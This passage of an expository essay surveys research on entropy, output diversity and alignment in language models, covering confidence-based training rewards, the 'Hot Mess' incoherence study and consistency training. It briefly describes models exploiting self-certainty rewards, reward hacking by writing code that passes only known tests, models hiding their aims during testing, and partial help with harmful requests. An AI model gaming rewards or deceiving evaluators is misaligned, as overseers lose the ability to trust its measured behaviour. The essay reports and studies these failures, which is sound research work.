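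Raising the temperature can restore a model's entropy without restoring useful variety in its answers. West and Potts raised it for each post-trained 8-billion-parameter model until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The post-trained models' numbers were still less uniform, because much of the extra probability went to tokens that were not valid answers. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports a similar failure on judgments of how likely something is. As the temperature rose, models often produced endless random tokens before their answers varied as much as people's.

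Asking for ten numbers at once made the overall frequencies more even, and some of the large post-trained models then came closer to uniform than the base model. But they rarely repeated a number. A list with no repeats was the most common result for every post-trained model, although ten truly random draws from eleven numbers produce such a list only about once in 650 tries. Measuring only the entropy of the overall frequencies would have missed this pattern.

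Predictability is a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game with seven hiding places against a program that could see the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models. Tulu is a family of openly documented post-training recipes.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
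|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

An ordinary opponent can't see a model's probabilities, so these figures measure how exploitable the models are in principle. West and Potts add that poor play may be good for safety, since people would mostly use the skill to play well in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

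The evidence on creative writing is thinner and only suggestive. Human judges compared four-line poems by the base model and two post-trained models, with only five poems per model on each of four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic, while the post-trained models wrote all the most pleasant ones. Judges' overall preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08), which would explain why training on preferences produces agreeable, similar poems.

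### When the spread disappears

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) followed this narrowing through each stage of training in two open models with published checkpoints, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. They gave the models 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a prime number under 50. For each task, they started the model's reply in up to 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers per opening.

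Samanta and colleagues compare the result to a liquid turning into a crystal. In the base models, the distribution of answers depended heavily on the opening. When asked for a digit, for example, a model might favour 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers followed nearly the same distribution whatever the opening, and it resembled one that the base model had already produced after a particular opening. They call that distribution the "seed". Preference training and reinforcement learning then usually moved more probability onto the seed's peaks, though not for numbers from 1 to 500. The share on those peaks ended up at 1.43 times the base model's for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tulu 3.

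The seed is identified by searching the base model's distributions for the one closest to the fine-tuned model's, so some resemblance is built in. But the search can't explain why the fine-tuned distributions became so similar to each other. A seed found in one model family also predicted where the other family's answers would settle, which suggests that the favoured numbers come from the text both families were trained on.

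A perfect random-digit generator has the highest possible conditional entropy given the prompt, and no mutual information between the prompt's wording and the digit. The base models did not meet the second condition, because the wording affected their answers. Fine-tuning largely removed this effect, but the fine-tuned models favored some digits over others. Some of the base models' extra entropy therefore came from sensitivity to wording, which is not useful for this task.

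### Adding noise to moral choices

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tested whether making models less certain brings their answers to moral dilemmas closer to people's. They used 32 open models and dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), 2.3 million people made 39.6 million choices in the survey.

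The scenarios vary along nine dimensions: the number of people, their age, fitness, gender and social status, whether they are humans or pets, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are obeying the law, and whether the car has to swerve. Each dimension has a preference score between −1 and 1, where zero means no preference. People's worldwide score for sparing the young is 0.49, which means they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the younger person than the older one. Kwon and colleagues calculated the nine scores for each model from 10,000 random scenarios and measured the straight-line distance between the model's scores and people's.

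They measured uncertainty on a separate set of 9,000 scenarios, 1,000 for each dimension. The model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", and they recorded the probability of each. They split the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which they call total entropy, into conditional entropy given the scenario and mutual information between scenario and choice. Two invented scenarios show how the three quantities can come apart:

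| Probability of "Case 1" in each scenario | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |
| 95% and 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A model can therefore have the maximum total entropy while being nearly certain in every dilemma.

To make the models less certain, Kwon and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal connections. Developers normally use dropout only in training, but Kwon and colleagues applied it while the models were answering. They applied it at a rate of 5% or 10% to the attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each earlier token.

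Total entropy and mutual information rose significantly, while conditional entropy barely changed. At the 10% rate, the distance from people's preferences fell for 24 of the 32 models, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. The average distance fell from 1.30 to 1.16. The seven that got worse were Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B and both versions of Vicuna.

| Model | Distance without dropout | Distance at 10% dropout |
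|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (largest improvement) | 1.81 | 1.30 |
| Llama-3-70B (closest to people) | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (largest deterioration) | 1.17 | 1.29 |

The gains largely held when the answer labels were changed from "Case 1/2" to "Option A/B". Models whose mutual information rose more also tended to make decisions that moved closer to people's. Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence can bring models' decisions closer to human moral intuitions.

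For most of these models, total entropy rose as the chosen measure of alignment improved. This is a good counterexample to the idea that better alignment always comes with lower entropy, but it is weaker evidence that the models' moral judgment improved.

### Did the noise improve the choices?

Random noise pulls preference scores towards zero, which can by itself bring a model's scores closer to people's. Suppose a model's score for sparing the young is 0.90 and people's is 0.49. Replacing a third of the model's choices with coin flips would lower its score to 0.60 and shrink the gap from 0.41 to 0.11, without any improvement in its moral judgement. If the model's score started at 0.30, the same noise would widen the gap from 0.19 to 0.29.

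Models sometimes exaggerate human preferences. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) introduced the distance that Kwon and colleagues use, and found that GPT-4 had stronger preferences than people for sparing humans over pets, larger groups, and those who obey the law. Some models also had preferences opposite to people's. Noise would move those scores closer to people's too, but they would still have the opposite sign.

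Two results fit this explanation. First, dropout could worsen alignment on age and species, where people have clear preferences and a pull towards zero can easily go too far. Second, in a blind test where three people answered 100 dilemmas, dropout reduced the mean squared error between their average choices and those of Qwen3-1.7B from 0.369 to 0.263. If the choices were coded as 0 and 1, predicting 0.5 for every dilemma would give an error of at most 0.25, so indifference would have done slightly better than the model with dropout.

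This explanation could still fit the rise in mutual information if each dilemma was run only once. Random noise should make a model's answers depend less on the dilemma, but with one run per dilemma, noise can look like mutual information. Suppose a model gives "Case 1" a probability of 90% in every dilemma, and dropout switches this to 10% in a random half of them. Conditional entropy stays at 0.47 bits, total entropy rises from 0.47 bits to one bit, and calculated mutual information rises from zero to 0.53 bits. This matches the pattern in the experiment, even though the content of the dilemmas had no influence on the answers. Kwon and colleagues do not say whether they averaged several dropout runs of each dilemma, which would have removed this effect.

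Dropout may instead have weakened the models' tendency to pick the same label, making their answers depend more on who was in the road. Repeated runs and a comparison with scores shrunk by a fixed fraction would help separate the two explanations. I suspect shrinkage accounts for a good part of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from these results.

The distance also doesn't measure how much a model's answers to the same dilemma vary. A model that always gave the same answer to the same dilemma would have zero conditional entropy, but it could still match people's score of 0.49 exactly by sparing the young in 74.5% of dilemmas and the old in the rest.

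Models' judgments can also get closer to people's without added noise. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) used the same distance measure on 75 model configurations. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a distance about 21% smaller. Reasoning at length before answering was associated with a further reduction, especially among small models.

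### Should a model match average opinion?

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' choices on each of 2,262 everyday requests for advice, written to have two possible courses of action. Ten people chose between the two for each request, and each of 25 models responded to it 20 times. Where people split about evenly, a model gave the same recommendation in more than 91% of its responses on average. When the researchers instead took one response from each of ten different models, agreement was still at least 83%.

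These models are far too certain by the arithmetic at the start of this section, but only if the target is to reproduce the split. Taubenfeld and colleagues say they do not argue that an assistant should sample its advice from the population. When people split 60/40, a model that copies the split agrees with a randomly chosen person 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always sides with the majority agrees 60% of the time. The right entropy is 0.67 nats for simulating this population and zero for agreeing with as many users as possible.

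Taubenfeld and colleagues think the collapse matters because always siding with the majority harms society. A model that always gives the same advice can push millions of people in one direction, whereas a friend who does so influences only a few.

Popular opinion may also be a poor moral standard. The Moral Machine rewards a model for valuing people by age, gender and social status to the same degree as the public does. In the 2023 study, Takemoto points out that a marked preference for sparing women conflicts with principles of equal treatment, including guidelines from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving. A car that ignored such traits would score zero on those dimensions, which would put it further from the public's preferences. Kwon and colleagues also leave open whether designers should copy human judgments or try to improve on them.

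The case for matching the distribution of human answers is much stronger when a model is simulating a survey, and there are better ways to do it than adding noise. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes earlier findings that a model's verbal estimate of how opinion divides is closer to the real distribution than its own answer probabilities, which tend to concentrate on one or two options. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained models to draw answers in proportions stated in the prompt, which cut the mismatch by 86% to 92% on opinion questions and by 80% to 91% on imaginary draws from an urn. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found that models trained to match human answers also matched them on new questions in the same domain, but that the training could damage other abilities, such as creativity.

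A model can match a population's opinions by accident. In *Speak vs. Know*, Mongolia was the second-closest match, out of 66 countries and regions, to the opinions OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct stated when it wasn't told whose to give. Mongolia's answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so a model could match them fairly well by spreading its estimates widely, without knowing anything about Mongolia.

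### Where variation is a fault

Matching the public's mix of answers would be a bad rule for dangerous requests, which a model should refuse every time. If 2% of people would help a stranger to poison someone, a model that matched them would help in one run out of 50.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) gave 28 models both clear and ambiguous moral scenarios. Most models followed common sense in the clear ones and were highly uncertain in the ambiguous ones, which is roughly how a well-aligned model should respond. However, most of the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were confident in both.

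A model can be confident on a clear question and still give a bad answer. In tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues, some frontier models mostly recommended the opposite of what people agreed on in 15% to 20% of the scenarios with a strong consensus. Low entropy would make matters worse in that 15% to 20%. It would also be a fault in the evenly divided scenarios if the aim were to reproduce opinion.

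### Random verdicts and steady descriptions

A model can represent disagreement without giving different verdicts on different runs. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes "distributional pluralism", in which a model's answers divide in the same way as a population's, from "Overton pluralism", in which a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A single response can do the latter. The difference has a large effect on entropy, as the 60/40 dilemma shows:

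| What the model does | Entropy over positions taken |
|---|---|
| Supports one side in 60% of runs and the other in 40% | 0.67 nats |
| Always supports the same side | 0 nats |
| Always explains both sides and how people divide | 0 nats |

If a model's answers vary in proportion to opinion in the population, a user who asks once gets only one side and can't tell that another run could have given the opposite verdict. A model that explains both sides every time has lower entropy and is more informative. But a model that always gives the same side has the same entropy, so a drop to zero could mean either that the model now describes the disagreement or that it now leaves it out.

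Lower output uncertainty can accompany better answers, as Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, drew five responses to each, and had GPT-4 classify them as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its position varied less between responses. GPT-4 also rated the chat model's answers as far more helpful, at 4.78 out of 5 against 2.21 for the base model. On a second set of open-ended questions, most of what the chat model left out was unhelpful. Developers can also train a model directly to present several views in one answer, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) did with a single small model.

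That doesn't contradict the narrow advice that Taubenfeld and colleagues found, because they instructed their models to commit to one course of action. A model may describe a disagreement fairly when a user asks about it, yet give the same recommendation to nearly everyone who insists on one. Some dilemmas also leave people undecided. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), on allocating scarce organs, people often declined to choose between closely matched patients, but models rarely did. The researchers therefore tested a version that explicitly offered a coin flip. A model that always recommended a coin flip between equally deserving patients would have a behaviour entropy of zero, even though each patient would have an equal chance.

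## Certainty as a training reward

The strongest evidence for a link between certainty and good performance comes from experiments that reward a model for being confident. Researchers give the model questions without providing the answers, then reinforce the responses it is most confident in. This often raises accuracy on mathematics and science tests.

### Rewarding low entropy

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use this training loop:

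1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. The software calculates the average token entropy of each response. The reward is the negative of that average.
3. Training makes a response more probable if its reward is above the group's average, and less probable if it is below.

If four responses have average entropies of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 nats, training makes the first two more probable and the last two less probable, whether or not any of them is correct.

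Prabhudesai and colleagues tested six assistants of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, training each model separately on each of five tests. As a check, they also tried rewarding the models only for putting the answer in the required format. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Before training | Format reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
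| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC, high-school competition | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME, harder competition | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

The confidence reward improved accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and test, and beat the format reward in 25. But some of the gain doesn't depend on confidence. One model's average accuracy over the five tests rose from 50.2% to 57.7% with the confidence reward, and to 52.8% when a coin flip decided the rewards.

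For every test except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions themselves, but without the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate test questions, Mistral gained 11 points, but the other five models gained about one point or less. Those five already scored at least 74%, so they had less room to improve.

### One problem and ten updates

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's weights directly to reduce the average token entropy of its responses, without using a reward. With ten updates on a single mathematics problem, they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 53.0% to 78.8% and its average over six tests of mathematics, logic and coding from 29.2% to 51.1%. That average equalled the best of seven comparison models, which were trained with correct answers on up to 230,000 problems.

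The method needs no answer during training, but Gao and colleagues used correct answers to choose a problem that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Average scores also differed by as much as a factor of two between runs with the same settings but different random seeds.

Other models gained much less or got worse. On four mathematics tests, the best average for Llama-3.1-8B was 24.3%, up from 23.6%. A model already trained with reinforcement learning fell from 44.1% to 39.1%.

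Ten updates on one problem can't teach a model much mathematics. The Qwen models may have improved because they had seen the test questions in pretraining. To rule this out, a later version of the work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, uses a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data without the test questions, and still reports substantial gains.

The improvement probably comes partly from following instructions better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found that this accounted for most of the early gains from confidence rewards in their models, while reasoning ability improved only a little. Some evidence also suggests that the direction of the entropy change matters less than it seems. Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, discusses an earlier finding that training with only an entropy-raising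 term improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH500 performance by 27.4%. If raising and lowering entropy can both help closely related models, some of the gain must have another cause.

### How sharpening helps and harms

The part of the gain that comes from confidence arises because training sharpens the distribution, moving probability towards answers the model already favoured.

Suppose we reward a model for giving its own most common answer to a question. With β = 1 in the formula for the best distribution, one full round of training multiplies the odds of that answer by e, or about 2.7. Before training, the model answers question 1 correctly 60% of the time. On question 2, it gives the right answer 35% of the time, the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers 25% of the time.

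| Rounds of training | Question 1: right answer | Question 2: favoured wrong answer | Question 2: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 97% | 93% | 4% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 0.6% |

Entropy falls almost to zero on both questions, though the model's answer is right on one and wrong on the other.

The effect on overall accuracy depends on the share of questions of each kind. If 70% are like question 1, accuracy starts at 52.5% and rises to about 70%. If only 30% are, it starts at 42.5% and falls to about 30%. Accuracy stays the same if about 47% are like question 1.

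He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that this kind of training eventually makes the model certain of its most common answer, provided that the answer stays the most common and every update raises its probability. They argue that other confidence rewards sharpen the distribution similarly.

They also trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for giving probable responses. The model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong on 22 of the problems, changed from wrong to right on two, and changed from right to wrong on one.

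Sharpening can still correct mistakes on other problems. When He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six problems where its most rewarded response was usually wrong, it learned each time to solve two problems it had not trained on. This is possible because the probability of a final answer is the total across all the lines of reasoning that lead to it, so changing how the model chooses its steps can change which answer is most likely.

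### Repetition and self-certainty

A model can also lower its average token entropy without settling on any answer. Suppose a 100-token response has an average entropy of 0.5 nats. If the model adds 900 tokens of repetition at 0.01 nats each, the average drops to about 0.06, which raises the reward even though the response is worse.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) saw an extreme case of this in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They rewarded low entropy in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model that already tended to repeat itself. After a few updates, it produced the same character over and over, whatever the prompt.

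Their own method, Intuitor, rewards a different measure, called self-certainty. If V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pⱼ is the probability of token j, self-certainty at one step is

−(1/V) × Σ ln(V × pⱼ),

and the reward is the average over all steps in the response. This is the KL divergence from an even distribution over the vocabulary to the model's distribution. Rewarding low entropy is equivalent to rewarding the KL divergence in the opposite direction, because that divergence equals ln V minus the entropy.

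The direction matters because entropy weights each token by its probability, while self-certainty weights all tokens equally. Self-certainty therefore depends heavily on how firmly the model has ruled out the unlikely tokens. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two measures can disagree about which distribution is more certain:

| Token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty (nats) |
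|---|---|---|
| 91%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 0.40 | 1.27 |
| 49.9%, 49.9%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.71 | 2.42 |

The second model is split evenly between two tokens, but its self-certainty is higher because it has almost excluded the other two.

Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty and low entropy as rewards by training the larger Qwen2.5-3B for two passes through the data. Accuracy reached a similar peak with both rewards. It stayed near that peak with self-certainty, but with low entropy it declined steadily and the model's responses grew longer.

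In the main experiment, one pass of self-certainty training raised Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 score from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% it reached when trained with correct answers. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, although the training problems were all mathematical. After training with correct answers, its LiveCodeBench score was 8.5%.

Models can exploit self-certainty rewards too. When a fixed copy of the starting model calculated the reward, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answers, and accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates. This didn't happen when the model calculated its own reward. But in the mutual-information experiments by Nam and colleagues, the method with a fixed scorer usually did better, so neither choice is reliably safer.

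### Longer training and other models

Most of these gains come early. Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen base models with three confidence rewards, including low entropy and self-certainty. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. The models also used fewer words that signal reconsideration, such as "but" and "wait". Models that had already been instruction-tuned gained little.

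He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 problems and found the same rise and fall with all five confidence rewards they tested. The rewards failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers the product.
- Rewarding low average entropy or high average log-probability led to repetition.
- Self-certainty and majority voting, which rewards the most common answer, declined most slowly.

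Even with the most stable settings they could find, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The reward had kept rising as accuracy fell.

Model families also differed in how soon they collapsed. In runs with majority voting, the rewards for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B stopped matching the correct answers within 40 updates, compared with about 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He and colleagues use the time to collapse as a measure of how well a model's confidence already matched correctness.

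*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether wrong answers cause the collapse. Training on a model's majority answers improved accuracy at first and then rapidly reduced it. When the researchers removed the wrong majority answers, performance stabilised. This is strong evidence that the model was reinforcing its own mistakes, but the remedy requires knowing which answers are wrong.

Small training sets can prevent collapse. He and colleagues saw none within 600 updates when they trained on 32 or 128 problems, but they did with 512 or more. With 32 problems, scores on other tests improved even when nearly all of the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a model can become certain about a few problems without changing much elsewhere. This may also help explain why Prabhudesai and colleagues found gains in tuned assistants, since their AIME and AMC sets had only 30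 and 83 questions.

### Two conditions

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, also report large gains in mathematics and coding, with smaller ones for Llama than for Qwen in mathematics. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, draw two conditions from that work for low entropy to be a useful reward:

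- The model already gives good answers a useful amount of probability.
- Its confidence correlates with correctness on the task.

The first condition isn't enough without the second. In the sharpening example, the right answer to question 2 started with a 35% probability and still fell to nearly zero.

When training compares responses to the same question, the second condition must be that the more confident responses *to a given question* are more often right. Suppose a model is confident and usually right on easy questions, and unsure and often wrong on hard ones. Confidence then correlates with correctness over the whole test. But if right and wrong responses to each question have the same average entropy, the reward doesn't favor the right ones on average. A study that pools all questions can therefore make the reward look more useful than it is.

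Overconfidence after post-training doesn't necessarily break this condition, because the reward depends on the ranking of responses. A model that is 99% confident in its right answers and 95% confident in its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but its right answers still rank higher.

### From correct answers to good conduct

Both conditions could also hold for behavior. They seem to have held when Shen and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B better at resisting jailbreaks by rewarding low entropy. But the researchers could establish this only by classifying responses as safe or harmful.

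If a model started out behaving differently, the same kind of training could make its conduct worse, because the reward does not depend on which behaviour is right. In Larsen's tests, one model gave partial help with a harmful request more often than it refused or answered fully. Rewarding the most common behaviour would push that model towards giving partial help every time. Rewarding low token entropy might push it towards refusing, if its refusals were the most predictable text.

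Agarwal and colleagues expect the method to be less suitable for alignment with human values, where confidence is not a reliable guide to quality. They tested it on a task that involves reasoning about individual people's values. Qwen2.5 did poorly without training on labelled examples, and lowering its entropy did not help. This result covers only one task and one model family, but it is more relevant to conduct than any of the mathematics results. On some questions, a model's answers should vary as people's do. Once its answers are as concentrated as people's, sharpening them further would move the model away from that target.

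I think the lack of correct answers to check against is a bigger obstacle than the conditions. Even in mathematics, researchers relied on correct answers that were not part of the reward. Gao and colleagues used them to choose the training problem, Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop, and He and colleagues used them to detect the collapse. A developer who trained for confident conduct without labelled examples would see only the reward, which can keep rising as behaviour gets worse. A model that repeated a single character would be easy to notice, but a gradual shift towards partial help with harmful requests could look like successful training.

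## Consistency: steady good behaviour and steady bad behaviour

A model that gives partial help with a harmful request on every run is more predictable than one that sometimes refuses, but it isn't safer. Statisticians distinguish between bias, which is how far a system's average result is from its target, and variance, which is how widely its results scatter.

Suppose two AI systems control the heating in a building that should stay at 20°C. System A always heats it to 23°C. System B heats it to 17°C on half the days and 23°C on the rest. Both miss by three degrees every day, so both have an average squared error of 9. In general,

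average squared error = bias² + variance,

where variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average. System A has a bias² of 9 and no variance. System B averages exactly 20°C, so it has no bias and a variance of 9.

Only the bias depends on the target. If the right temperature were 23°C, A would have no error and B's average squared error would double to 18, but neither variance would change.

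Bias² and variance can be added in the same way for conduct. A failure counts as 1 and an acceptable response as 0, with 0 as the target. If a model fails on a share q of its runs, its bias² is q² and its variance is q(1 − q), which add up to q.

| Failure rate | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
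| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

Variance, like entropy, is the same at failure rates of 10% and 90%, but bias is not.

Making a model steadier by majority vote helps when its failure rate is below one half, which is also when variance makes up most of the error. As the last column shows, a vote among 11 independent runs cuts a failure rate of 30% to about 8%, but raises one of 70% to about 92%.

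### The Hot Mess study

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to study how capable models fail. A model might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no consistent goal. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the variance summed over the questions in a test, divided by the total error. It ranges from zero, when every error is consistent, to one, when all the error comes from variance.

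Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead ran the same trained model repeatedly on each question. They used several kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU
- SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real software problems and unit tests check the result
- questions about a model's attitudes to matters such as its own survival or changes to its goals
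- an artificial task in which small models imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025. The language-model experiments generally used at least 30 samples per question. On the multiple-choice tests, these samples came from prompts with ten different sets of example questions, three samples per set.

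For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure replaces squared error with cross-entropy. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI stated a probability for each option. Suppose there are two options, and a model gives the right one 90% in half its runs and 10% in the other half. Its average cross-entropy is 1.20 nats, of which 0.69 is bias and 0.51 is variance. Variance here measures disagreement between runs rather than uncertainty within a run, so a model that always gave both options 50% would have the same bias but no variance, even though its stated probabilities have the highest possible entropy.

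### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They sorted questions by average reasoning length and, because harder questions usually take longer, also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-median length had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, they call the link with longer tasks their most robust finding.

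The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, the errors of larger models were more coherent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 did not.

Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as a model improves. Suppose bias² falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in a larger model, and variance falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Total error halves, but the share due to variance rises from 50% to 60%. Similarly, on the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias as the models grew.

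In the artificial task, too, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and each took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. They always chose the most likely next token, so their output entropy for a given starting point was zero, and the variance came from differences between starting points.

### Reducing variance without changing bias

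Averaging several attempts reduces variance but does not change bias. Hägele and colleagues tested this by sampling 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, so the average of four answers had a quarter of the variance of a single answer.

If variance accounts for 0.6 of a total error of 1.0, averaging four answers cuts the error to 0.55. Averaging more answers can't cut it below 0.4, the part due to bias. Averaging is also impractical for many real tasks, since a model that has deleted a file can't try again. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

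Other ways of making a model steadier can increase its bias. Suppose a model fails 70% of the time, and training on its own confidence makes it settle on its most common behaviour. It then fails every time, so variance falls from 0.21 to zero while bias² rises from 0.49 to 1. A looser prompt can have a similar effect. *From Drift to Hot Mess Failures* points out that it sometimes lets a model fall back on a generic response, which is more stable across runs but can be systematically wrong.

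A fall in variance also means something different when the training objective is wrong. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. As a model becomes more capable, they expect its variance and the first gap to shrink towards zero. Better training towards the same objective can't close the second gap, so a very capable model with a badly chosen objective would consistently do something people didn't intend. They believe their tasks had no serious problem with their objectives, so the finding that long tasks produce mostly inconsistent errors may not apply where the objective is faulty.

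### Criticism and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the word "incoherence" misleads readers because, in ordinary English, it suggests a confused and ineffective agent. A model that fails on only 1% of runs can be highly effective and still have an error-incoherence of 99%. A co-author of the study agreed in a comment that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and the team revised the blog summary to clarify the meaning.

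RobertM also asks why a model whose errors are mostly variance should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the study, replies that such a model would be less dangerous because any unintended goal it pursued would vary across copies and over time. This is a good reply when the errors differ from one another, as System B's do. It is weaker when failures are rare but identical. If a model leaks a user's password in 1% of its runs, 99% of the error is variance, yet every failure is the same harmful act.

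They also disagree about model size. RobertM says that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein points to two of the three main comparisons, in which more capable systems had more incoherent errors. One is the artificial task. The other is a small survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, companies and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither measured the errors of an ordinary language model. The evidence on size is mixed, and the revised blog summary calls the relationship "inconsistent".

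The result on longer reasoning has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. A commenter on RobertM's post called it obvious, because harder tasks produce more mistakes whether or not a model has a wrong goal. Comparing attempts at the same question largely removes differences in difficulty, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. A model may reason for longer because it is undecided, or a long argument may make more answers look defensible. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* also argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

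Another commenter objected that varied behaviour is sometimes best, as in games and creative writing. Hägele and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring bias only on tasks with well-defined targets, such as a correct answer or a set of passing tests. Their measure would have to change to work on questions where good answers should vary.

The most serious dispute concerns deception. RobertM says the study assumes away models that hide their aims during testing. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But the bias would show up only when the model acted on its aims. If it gave the right answer in every test, its measured bias and variance would both be zero.

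### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training encourages a model to give similar outputs across repeated samples, different wordings or different answer formats, without anyone having to label the right answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, by Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether this training reduces bad behaviour or makes it worse.

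They began with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained copies to misbehave, which produced 108 misaligned models. Each had one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking:** exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that works only on the known tests.
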